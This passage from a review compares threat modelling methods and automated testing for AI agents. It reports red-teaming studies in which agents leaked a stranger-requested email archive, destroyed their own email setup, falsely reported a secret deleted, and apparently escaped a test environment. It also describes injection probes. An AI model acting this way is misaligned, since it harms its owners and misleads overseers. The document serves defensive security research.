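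In both experiments, the students also reported more spoofing, tampering, information disclosure and denial of service than repudiation or elevation of privilege. This is partly because STRIDE does not apply every threat type to every kind of element, but Tuma and Mbaka note that experts' analyses tend to be more balanced across the types. A checklist can remind a beginner to consider elevation of privilege, the most important type for the shop's assistant, without helping them much to work out what it would look like in a particular system.

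### A long list or a useful one

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, worked with professional threat analysts in the car industry. Two teams assessed a phone app that drivers and technicians use to update vehicle software. They had three hours of training, then up to six hours for the task.

One team of three used STRIDE, element by element. The other team, of four including a trainee, used eSTRIDE. In this version, the team first marks on the diagram which assets matter most, whether the main concern is their confidentiality, integrity or availability, and which protections are already in place. It then looks for threats by following the most important assets through the system, skipping parts that seem well protected. In the shop, an assessor would trace customers' addresses from the database to the assistant and into the replies, and might never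 discuss a flood of long emails.

| | STRIDE team | eSTRIDE team |
|---|---|---|
| Threats documented | 27 | 13 |
| Correct, high priority | 4 | 8 |
| Correct, medium priority | 2 | 1 |
| Correct, low priority | 6 | 4 |
| Too little information to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 |

A threat counted as correct if it was in the right place on the diagram, was consistent with the team's assumptions, and came with either a realistic attack or a specific weakness. The 15 unjudged threats met the first two conditions but included neither a realistic attack nor a specific weakness. One of them read, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The eSTRIDE team described the same threat by saying what data an attacker could collect and what that data would give access to.

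Vague entries are less useful to whoever has to act on the list. "The assistant can be hacked" gives the shop's owner nothing to fix, whereas "a customer's email can make the assistant look up someone else's record" points to the database account. The list of 27 threats contained one fewer correct threat than the list of 13, and half as many high-priority ones. Thirteen of the 15 vague entries were low priority, and the eSTRIDE team had discussed eight of them but judged the attacks it thought of infeasible.

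Focusing on important assets also had a drawback. The eSTRIDE team missed six correct threats that the STRIDE team found, two of medium priority and four of low priority. It skipped three of them by following the method and judged the other three infeasible.

The STRIDE team missed five threats that the eSTRIDE team found, four of them high priority. Its members were experienced and had used the checklist to consider the relevant parts of the system, but they saw no way to attack those parts. In one case they wrote that "Repudiation is not a problem." More discussion of possible attacks might have helped, and the team had time for it because it finished about an hour early.

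The comparison is weak evidence that eSTRIDE is the better method, because only one team used each method. Student teams using the same variant of STRIDE found anywhere from none to ten correct threats, so a difference of four between two teams could come from the people on them rather than the method. The researchers acknowledge this and mention that some of them had created eSTRIDE. Its users may have guessed it was the new method and tried harder.

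On both teams, several people worked for several hours. Their results work out to about 1.0 correct threats per person-hour for the STRIDE team and 0.65 for the eSTRIDE team, compared with roughly 0.7 to 1.8 in the student experiments. If one correct threat per person-hour is typical, finding ten threats in each of 200 agents would take about 2,000 person-hours, or roughly a year of work for one person. The last few threats would probably take longer to find than the first few.

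### Who decides that a threat is real

Tuma and colleagues left out the 15 vague threats when they calculated precision, so both teams scored 100%. Counting those threats as incorrect would have given the STRIDE team 44%, about the same as the students in the replication. Mbaka and Tuma were stricter and counted a threat as incorrect if it had no description or no stated assumptions, even if the student had chosen the right element and threat type. Only seven of one team's 70 threats counted as correct, and its 63 errors made up nearly half of the 135 in its group. The precision figures from these two studies therefore can't show whether professionals are more accurate than students.

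Mbaka and Tuma also guarded against long lists by grading the students only on participation, because students who expect marks for results tend to submit more threats. A consultant who wants to look thorough might also list more threats.

The answer key can also be wrong. Mbaka and Tuma checked each reported threat against a list. One of them had compiled it from the first experiment, and the two had then discussed it. A real threat that a student reported but the list omitted would probably have counted as an error.

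In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used applications in which programmers had deliberately planted flaws for people to practise finding. These flaws are known to exist, regardless of expert opinion. AzureGoat, a cloud application, has seven. VulnBank, an imitation bank, has 63, including ten in an AI customer support feature that has much in common with the shop's assistant.

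The researchers compared Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which is based on STRIDE, with ThreMoLIA, their own tool, which uses a language model. No human assessors took part. Both tools received a diagram and a description of each application, but not the list of flaws. For VulnBank, ThreMoLIA also had further attempts with extra documentation, and its best result combines two of them.

| Application | Planted flaws | Microsoft's tool | ThreMoLIA, first attempt | ThreMoLIA, best result |
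|---|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| VulnBank | 63 | 35 | 46 | 58 |
| Both | 70 | 39 | 53 | 65 |

The best result was 26 flaws ahead of Microsoft's tool, but the first attempt was only 14 ahead. Nearly half of the lead therefore came from the extra attempts and documentation, which Microsoft's tool did not get.

Microsoft's tool missed all ten AI flaws, while ThreMoLIA's best runs covered them all. This is the clearest support so far for the claim that STRIDE needs additions for AI. However, the result is for a program, and a person using the same six threat types might have noticed that customers' text reaches a model and asked what that text could do there.

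Marking still depends on human judgement even when the flaws are deliberate. An expert counted a flaw as covered if any reported threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable. This rule could favour vague threats, since "the phone can be hacked" arguably describes many flaws.

The score also does not penalise false alarms, so a tool could get close to full marks by reporting every threat in a catalogue for every part of the system. Adamov and colleagues rightly argue that a threat can be valid even if nobody planted a matching flaw, because there is no limit to the number of threats one could list. But an owner who has to read the report would also want to know its precision.

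The researchers also acknowledge that the language model might have seen the two applications during training. They renamed both, though a model might still recognise a familiar design.

### Does the organisation become more secure?

Finding threats does little good unless someone acts on them. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues followed 25 people at New York City Cyber Command after they learned a structured method in 2017. The organisation defends the computer systems of a city government with more than 300,000 employees. The participants had worked in IT and security for nearly 15 years on average, but none had applied a threat modelling method before.

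They learned Center of Gravity, which comes from military planning. An assessor using it takes these steps:

1. State the objective, such as answering the shop's customers without exposing their data.
2. Identify the asset on which everything else depends. For the shop, this might be the assistant.
3. List what that asset does, what it needs in order to do it, and how each of those needs could fail. The assistant needs access to the orders, and this would fail if a stranger could control it.
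4. List who or what could cause each failure, including accidents, and what they would need.
5. Write a plan of defences.

Each participant had a one-hour class, then spent up to an hour applying the method to their own job with a researcher present. They took 37 minutes on average to produce a plan. Together they proposed 147 defences. They said about a third were new, a third would improve something the city already had, and the rest were already in place.

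Two senior managers judged the plans together. They thought 24 of the 25 would deal with the threats identified, but only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately. The managers knew the city's systems well and spotted a fake plan the researchers had included as a check. But they worked for the same organisation, and nobody recorded which threats the participants had missed.

A month later, 20 participants said they regularly used ideas from the method, and 21 had put at least one of their defences into practice. After 120 days, the researchers examined the city's records for three of the new defences.

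| Defence | Recorded result |
|---|---|
| A second login step for 80 accounts | Stopped attempts to take over five privileged accounts |
| 1,331 new sensors on computers that nobody had been monitoring | Detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical |
| A 24-hour trial of rewards for outsiders who report flaws | Three unknown flaws in a public web server, which the city then fixed |

Unlike the classroom experiments, these results come from real systems and real attackers. They are good evidence that the defences were worth having, but weaker evidence for the method, because a second login step is standard advice that an experienced colleague might have given without it. Stevens and colleagues reply that the city already followed the official standards and still lacked these measures. Something about the exercise clearly prompted people to act.

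The effect may have come from the method, or from setting aside two hours to think about security and then getting attention from managers. A second group that spent the same two hours listing threats in its own way would have helped to separate these explanations. Stevens and colleagues tested only one method because 25 people, many with different jobs, were too few to divide. The participants were also volunteers, so they may have been keener than their colleagues.

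The managers' ratings of accuracy did not differ significantly by participants' role, education or years in IT. This might mean that the method helped less experienced people catch up. But nearly all the ratings were favourable and the sample was small, so the trial could easily have missed a real advantage for experienced staff.

### When people like a method

After using Center of Gravity, 23 of the 25 participants in New York said it was useful in their daily work. People tend to abandon methods they dislike, so these opinions matter, but they are a poor guide to whether the method finds more threats.

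A catalogue is a list of known threats and controls that comes with a method "to remedy the lack of security expertise", according to *The role of catalogues of threats and security controls* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015). That study worked with air traffic management professionals to examine whether a catalogue written for a particular field has a different effect from a general one. *Which security catalogue is better for novices* (2015) reports a similar comparison with 18 master's students. The students found the specialised catalogue easier to use and thought it made the method more useful, but the method worked no better with it.

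The same could be true of the new threat lists for AI agents. An assessor might well prefer OWASP's list to STRIDE because its examples look familiar, but find no more threats with it. However, an experiment with 18 students could only have detected a large difference. The ten flaws that Microsoft's tool missed also suggest that a general list may cover agents less well.

In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) asked 21 people to assess AI products, first without a tool and then with one. The participants included graduate students and researchers, and all had used AI in the past year. Each chose or invented a product and drew a diagram of how they would assess its ethical, legal and security risks. They then used RiskLens, which looks for past AI incidents relevant to the product, describes how something similar might happen, and suggests ratings and precautions. Afterwards, they could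 revise their diagram.

Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the survey, including completeness, rigour and their own confidence. One said that at first "my judgment was just like a gut feeling", but that the incident reports made it possible to justify a rating. Another started with technical risks and added ethics and governance after using the tool.

This study comes close to directly comparing experience-based judgement with a structured aid, but participants provided all the ratings. Nobody independently judged the plans or checked whether the added risks were real, so the study did not measure whether the threats were correct. People who spend up to two hours on a task may also prefer their second draft whatever tool they used, and no group revised its plans without RiskLens. Tang and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. The increase in confidence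 is by itself weak evidence that the plans improved, because confidence only weakly predicted accuracy in Allodi and colleagues' study of vulnerability scoring.

To test whether RiskLens picks relevant incidents, Tang and colleagues compared its recommendations with those of a simpler program that looks for similar wording. The language model GPT-4o rated the RiskLens recommendation as more relevant to the product in 212 of 246 comparisons (86%).

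That figure probably overstates RiskLens's performance, because the researchers used GPT-4o's relevance ratings both to train the tool and to evaluate it. A human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of a sample of 50 pairs (a kappa of 0.71), which is some reassurance, although the rater was one of the researchers. Even a relevant incident shows only that a failure happened to a similar product, so someone still has to work out whether it could happen to the product being assessed.

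### Comparing a method with experts working freely

An organisation that already employs a good security engineer needs to know whether a structured method would find threats that the engineer misses. The STRIDE experiments had no group working without a method. The interviews with medical device experts let people work as they liked, but no other group assessed the same devices with a prescribed method. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) note in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* that even studies of how organisations use threat modelling in practice are few.

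Students are suitable for testing whether beginners can use a method, but not whether it helps someone with 15 years' experience. De Gramatica and colleagues' study is unusual in comparing security experts with non-experts. To separate the effect of the method from that of experience, an experiment needs both experts and beginners, with some of each group using the method and others working without it. If beginners with the method matched experts without it, the method could substitute for experience, at least on that system. If experts also did better with the method, experienced engineers would have a reason to use it too.

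A deliberately vulnerable copy of the shop's assistant would make a good test system. The researchers would know which flaws they had planted, and they could check any unexpected attack a participant reported by trying it. This would settle many disputes about what counts as a real threat, but it would not help with threats that nobody can safely test, such as dishonesty by the model's supplier.

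Finding enough people would be harder. If results varied as much as they did among the student teams, the study would need nearly 50 teams in each of the four groups to detect a difference of two correct threats per team. Experts may also be unwilling to give the time, as Jamil and colleagues found.

Researchers could use fewer participants if each person assessed two similar agents, which would cancel out some of the variation in skill. Everyone would assess the first agent without a structured method. Half would then learn the method before assessing the second agent, while the other half would again work without it. The group that never learns the method is necessary because people may improve with practice alone. The unstructured assessment has to come first because someone who has learned STRIDE can't work as if they had never seen it.

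## Attack testing and language models as ways to assess more systems

A company with 200 agents can't wait for an ideal experiment on how to assess them, and it probably can't afford to have an expert study each one for a week. It can cover more agents with the same staff in two ways. Testers can attack the agents directly, by hand or with a program, and language models can do some of the assessor's reading and rating.

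### How much work there is

At the rate seen in the STRIDE studies, finding ten threats in each of 200 agents would take about 2,000 hours. *Towards Efficiency and Quality Assurance in Threat Analysis of Software Systems* (2018), a thesis on ordinary software, reports that its industrial partners confirmed that existing methods take a lot of labour and don't guarantee the quality of the result.

Skilled people are also scarce. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that the world was short of about 4.7 million security professionals, up 19%. The estimate is from ISC2, which sells certifications to these professionals and so has an interest in reporting a shortage.

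The 2,000 hours would cover only one round of assessments, and agents can change after they are assessed. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agents of Chaos* that an OpenClaw agent can rewrite the files that hold its own operating instructions. A conversation can therefore change its behaviour without a new model or tool to alert the assessor. If each of the 200 agents changed enough to need a full review every three months, the work would rise to 8,000 hours a year, or about four full-time jobs.

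An organisation can reduce the work of reassessment by repeating only the parts that a change affects. If the online shop's supplier replaces the language model, the assessor's notes on what the database account can reach are still correct, but the results of earlier attack tests may not be. A new refund tool would affect both.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine, with email accounts, long-term memory and access to the chat service Discord. Four of them used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to break the agents in any way they liked. They found at least ten significant security breaches.

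| What a researcher who didn't own the agent asked for | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Delete an email containing a secret | Wiped its own email setup, after checking twice that the researcher wanted this |
| List recent emails, supposedly to solve an urgent problem | Sent details of 124 emails, and later the full text of nine that had nothing to do with the researcher |
| Send the Social Security number in an email | Refused, but sent the whole email, including the number, when asked for that instead |
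| Help to send email under a false identity | Refused |

A threat model would probably have predicted the leaked emails. The agents could read their owners' mail and took instructions from strangers, which breaks the rule that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing.

The first case would have been harder to predict. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, and the researcher kept pressing it to find another way. To protect a stranger's secret, it ended up destroying something its owner needed. An assessor working from a diagram would have had to think of the missing tool, the persistent stranger and the agent's drastic solution together. Open-ended testing can uncover such combinations even if nobody thought of them beforehand.

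The agent also reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email in his mailbox on the provider's website. Testers should therefore check what actually happened to the system rather than rely on the agent's account. Attacks that appear to succeed need the same check, since an agent might claim to have sent data that never left the system.

This kind of testing takes a lot of work. If the twenty researchers spent only a tenth of their working time on it, that would be 160 hours, or about 27 hours per agent. Testing 200 agents equally thoroughly would then take more than 5,000 hours. Setting up a realistic test also takes time. Shapira and colleagues found that the agents often got stuck during setup, and that giving them email accounts required a lot of human help.

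### Why ten breaches don't give a failure rate

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, even if all other attempts fail. Shapira and colleagues say they aimed to demonstrate such weaknesses, not to estimate how often agents fail.

Calculating a failure rate would require a count of comparable attempts. The researchers were free to change their approach until something worked, which is a good way to find weaknesses but makes attempts hard to count. For example, a conversation in which someone asks for the same thing in six ways could count as one attempt or six. The researchers also shared the agents, so one person's success may have given others ideas.

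Even a proper count would give only the success rate of AI researchers attacking these six agents. The agents had unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights, and Shapira and colleagues describe the system as being at an early stage of development. An agent with fewer permissions might have been harder to exploit or done less damage.

Failed attacks are informative only if there are many of them. If a tester sends the same malicious email n times and it never works, she can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 3 ÷ n, provided the attempts are independent. The rate could still be as high as 10% after 30 failures, or 1% after 300.

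The 3 ÷ n limit applies to one email and one version of the agent. A differently worded email might work every time. Few people would send 300 copies of each wording by hand, but a program can do so easily.

### Automated attacks inside the workflow

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to automate such tests. The researchers work for the chip maker NVIDIA and for Lakera, which sells security products for AI. They tested NVIDIA's research assistant, AI-Q, which writes reports using tools and a series of reasoning steps. Other AI models help find and evaluate the risks in a sandbox, under human oversight.

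The framework attaches probes at several points in the agent's workflow. Injection probes insert malicious content, and evaluation probes check how it has affected the agent's work. The framework tests inside the workflow because a problem in one component can cause harm elsewhere. Ghosh and colleagues argue that CVSS is unsuitable for judging harm to an agent's users because it rates individual vulnerabilities and can miss these system-wide effects.

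In the shop, an injection probe could plant an instruction in an order record. Evaluation probes could then check the assistant's next database query, its draft reply and the email it sends. Suppose the draft contains another customer's address, but a filter removes the address before the email goes out. A test that examined only the email would record a failed attack. The probes would show that the model had followed the instruction and that the filter was the shop's only protection. The owner would know to keep the filter, and might want a second safeguard in case the filter failed.

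Ghosh and colleagues have published records of 10,796 complete runs of AI-Q. The main set on security attacks contains 2,596 runs without defences and 2,600 with them. A similar set on harmful content has 2,200 of each. Another 400 runs involve no attack and could help to show whether the defences interfere with normal work.

Running attacks with and without a defence can measure how much the defence reduces an attack's chance of success, which a MATRA analyst has to estimate. If 10% of attacks succeeded in 2,600 independent runs, the margin of error would be only slightly more than one percentage point. But if those runs were 26 attacks tried 100 times each, the tester would know a lot about those 26 attacks while still knowing very little about how often a different attack would succeed.

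The runs also can't show how AI-Q would respond to attacks the program never generated. The incident in which an agent wiped its own email setup came from a long conversation with a persistent stranger. A program that plants one sentence and checks the output would not have found this failure, but a language model acting as the stranger might have.

These two studies can't show whether human or automated attackers find more weaknesses for the same money, because they tested different agents with different permissions. An organisation could find out on a small scale by having both kinds of attacker test the same agent on the same budget. It should count distinct weaknesses, because a program could easily produce hundreds of successful attacks that all exploit the same weakness.

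### Turning a diagram into a threat list

Language models can also assess a design before there is anything to attack. ASTRIDE, which Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRIDE*, built for AI agents, adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to agents, such as prompt injection. It works as follows:

1. Someone uploads a diagram of the system, such as a data flow diagram.
2. Three models that can interpret images examine it separately. Each lists the threats it finds, the parts they affect, how severe they are and what to do about them.
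3. A program combines the three lists into a single prompt.
4. A fourth model compares the lists, resolves conflicts and writes the final threat list.

The developers generated about 1,200 artificial examples, each pairing a diagram with a list of threats and countermeasures, and trained the image models on about 800 of them in less than half an hour. In one published example, a model found only prompt injection before training, but afterwards it also found that an attacker could corrupt the information the agent was working from and get it to misuse its tools.

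The evidence Bandara and colleagues present doesn't establish their conclusion that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification". They report how closely the models' answers matched the examples during training and show a few sample outputs, but they don't report precision or recall, or compare ASTRIDE with human experts. They also saw signs of overfitting, meaning that a model has partly learned the particular training examples and may do worse on new ones.

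They kept about 200 of the examples for testing and could have calculated precision and recall on these. But because a program generated the examples, a high score would mostly show that the models had learned to reproduce that program's definition of a threat. Diagrams of real agents, with threats confirmed by attack, would be a much better test.

The three image models were trained on the same kind of data, so they may also make the same mistakes. The fourth model can resolve a disagreement between them, but it is unlikely to catch a threat that all three missed.

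ASTRIDE also depends on what is in the diagram. The shop's diagram has an arrow from the assistant to the database, but it doesn't show that the assistant's account can read every customer's record. An experienced engineer would probably ask about the account's permissions. An automated tool might warn about database access in general, but it couldn't detect this particular problem unless someone gave it the account's permission settings.

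The evidence is better for other tools that use language models. In the comparison by Adamov and colleagues, ThreMoLIA covered more of the planted flaws than Microsoft's tool, though some of that lead came from extra attempts and documents. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that language models speed up the work and find some plausible threats that aren't in the reference list, but that their threat models lack the depth and reliability of experts'. For now, a threat list from a language model is probably most useful as a first draft for a person to correct.

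### Five models rate a business partner

Pinto and colleagues tested whether language models rate risks as people do. They invented a company that wanted access to another firm's network and data, and wrote its answers to 18 questions about its security. Most of the answers were reassuring, with a few admitted weaknesses, as real answers to such questionnaires tend to be. Fifty professionals in security and IT rated the risk in each answer from 0 to 10. Five language models from 2025 each did the same five times.

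| Who rated the answers | Average rating |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.73 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.87 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 2.92 |
| 18 less senior professionals | 3.12 |
| 32 senior or expert professionals | 3.87 |

The models' ratings averaged 1.94 overall and the people's averaged 3.60. Pinto and colleagues report that the differences were statistically significant in every comparison, but their own figures show that ChatGPT's ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the less senior professionals. The choice of model also mattered more than seniority, since the gap between DeepSeek and ChatGPT was nearly twice the gap between the two groups of people.

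These differences could easily affect a decision. If the firm investigated every answer with an average rating of at least 2.5, it would investigate all 18 answers using the people's ratings but only four using the models' ratings.

The models agreed better with people about which answers were worse, with a correlation of 0.81 between their average ratings. However, this correlation depends heavily on one answer, in which the company admitted that it had no record of about 15% of its software. Both the people and the models gave that answer their highest average rating. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.66.

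Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk. That assumes the people were right, which can't be checked because the company is fictional and has no record of attacks. In one answer, the company said it had records of about 98% of its equipment. People rated the risk in that answer at 3.7 on average, while the five models gave ratings between 0.6 and 1.8. Experienced people may have good reason to worry about the missing 2%, or to distrust a company's description of its own security, but they may also be too suspicious. Individual ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44 points, so if there is a correct rating at all, many of the 50 people must have been wrong.

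Adding 1.66 points to every model rating would close the average gap between the models and the experts, but this would not be evidence that the adjusted ratings were more accurate.

The study was about an ordinary company, so it does not directly show how well language models rate the risks of AI agents. Newer models might also give different ratings. An organisation that replaces its rating model should therefore have the old and new models rate the same cases before comparing this year's scores with last year's.

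### Does a model's advice help people check threats?

If a program produces a long list of possible threats, someone has to decide which are real. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, planned an experiment with practitioners on this task and published the design in advance. They first ran a pilot with 41 master's students. Each student judged ten real threats and ten false ones, in two scenarios about common software development tasks. Some students had a data flow diagram, some had to ask ChatGPT-3.5 for advice, some had both aids, and some had neither.

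| What the students had | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | False threats accepted, out of 10 | Correct judgements, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Model's advice | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram and model's advice | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students who had the model's advice accepted more threats, both real and false. Those with only the advice accepted two more real threats than students with neither the advice nor the diagram, but also 1.6 more false ones, so they made hardly any more correct judgements. Students with both the diagram and the advice did little better than chance.

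The advice might still be useful when missing a threat is much worse than checking a false one. The shop's owner would probably accept an extra hour of checking if it revealed the problem with the database account. With 200 agents, however, checking false threats could take up much of the time the program was supposed to save.

These results are only suggestive, because each group had about ten students and those with the model's advice reported knowing less about security. The students with the model's advice all accepted the first advice it gave. An experienced person might question it, and a newer model might give better advice.

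The answer key is also debatable in places. One threat it lists as false is that an outsider could submit code to a project on GitHub. Mbaka and Tuma say the project's owner can set rules to prevent this, but a student could reasonably ask whether the owner had set them.

The results of the main experiment with practitioners don't seem to have been published. A related study, *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested the diagrams without a language model, with 98 students in two countries. Some students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. When students had both, the data flow diagram had no significant effect on how well they judged the threats, although they considered it more useful. Organisations therefore shouldn't assume that more material will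 make their reviewers more accurate.

### The same mistake 200 times

A program can give the same results every time and still miss half the threats. The fixed rules in Aviv and colleagues' scanner missed the same eight planted threats in all five runs. Someone who didn't know about those threats might have found the identical results reassuring. Pinto and colleagues also describe their models as consistent from one run to the next, but they don't report how much the ratings varied.

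Consistent mistakes matter more when one program assesses every agent. Suppose all 200 agents have a database account with too much access. If different people assess the agents and each overlooks the problem 30% of the time, about 60 agents will keep the flaw. A program that gives consistent results will miss the flaw in either all 200 agents or none. However, once someone discovers the gap, they can correct the program and run all 200 assessments again. With human assessors, the organisation would have to work out who had missed the problem.

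An organisation could find such gaps by including a few agents with deliberate flaws in each batch. If the program misses a planted flaw, the organisation knows to look for the same problem in the real agents. The same check would work for human assessors and give them some of the feedback they usually lack.

Attack tests can also help identify false alarms. If a language model flags a risk that a customer's email could make the shop's assistant reveal an address, a second program can send such emails to a copy of the assistant and look for addresses in the replies. A successful attack would confirm the threat, while repeated failures would make it less likely without ruling it out. People could then spend their time on threats that no program can safely test, and on deciding how much harm each threat would do.

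Attack tests carry their own risks. Shapira and colleagues kept their agents on separate virtual machines, but the agents could still use email and the web. After the incident with the secret, the agent published its own account of what happened on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. This did no harm because the secret was a made-up password. But a test agent needs outside connections to behave as it would in real use, and each one is another way for the test to affect people who aren't part of it.

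The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face began in a supposedly isolated test environment. The account in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* doesn't settle whether someone misjudged the isolation or whether the procedure for checking it failed. Either way, the test environment itself needed a security assessment.
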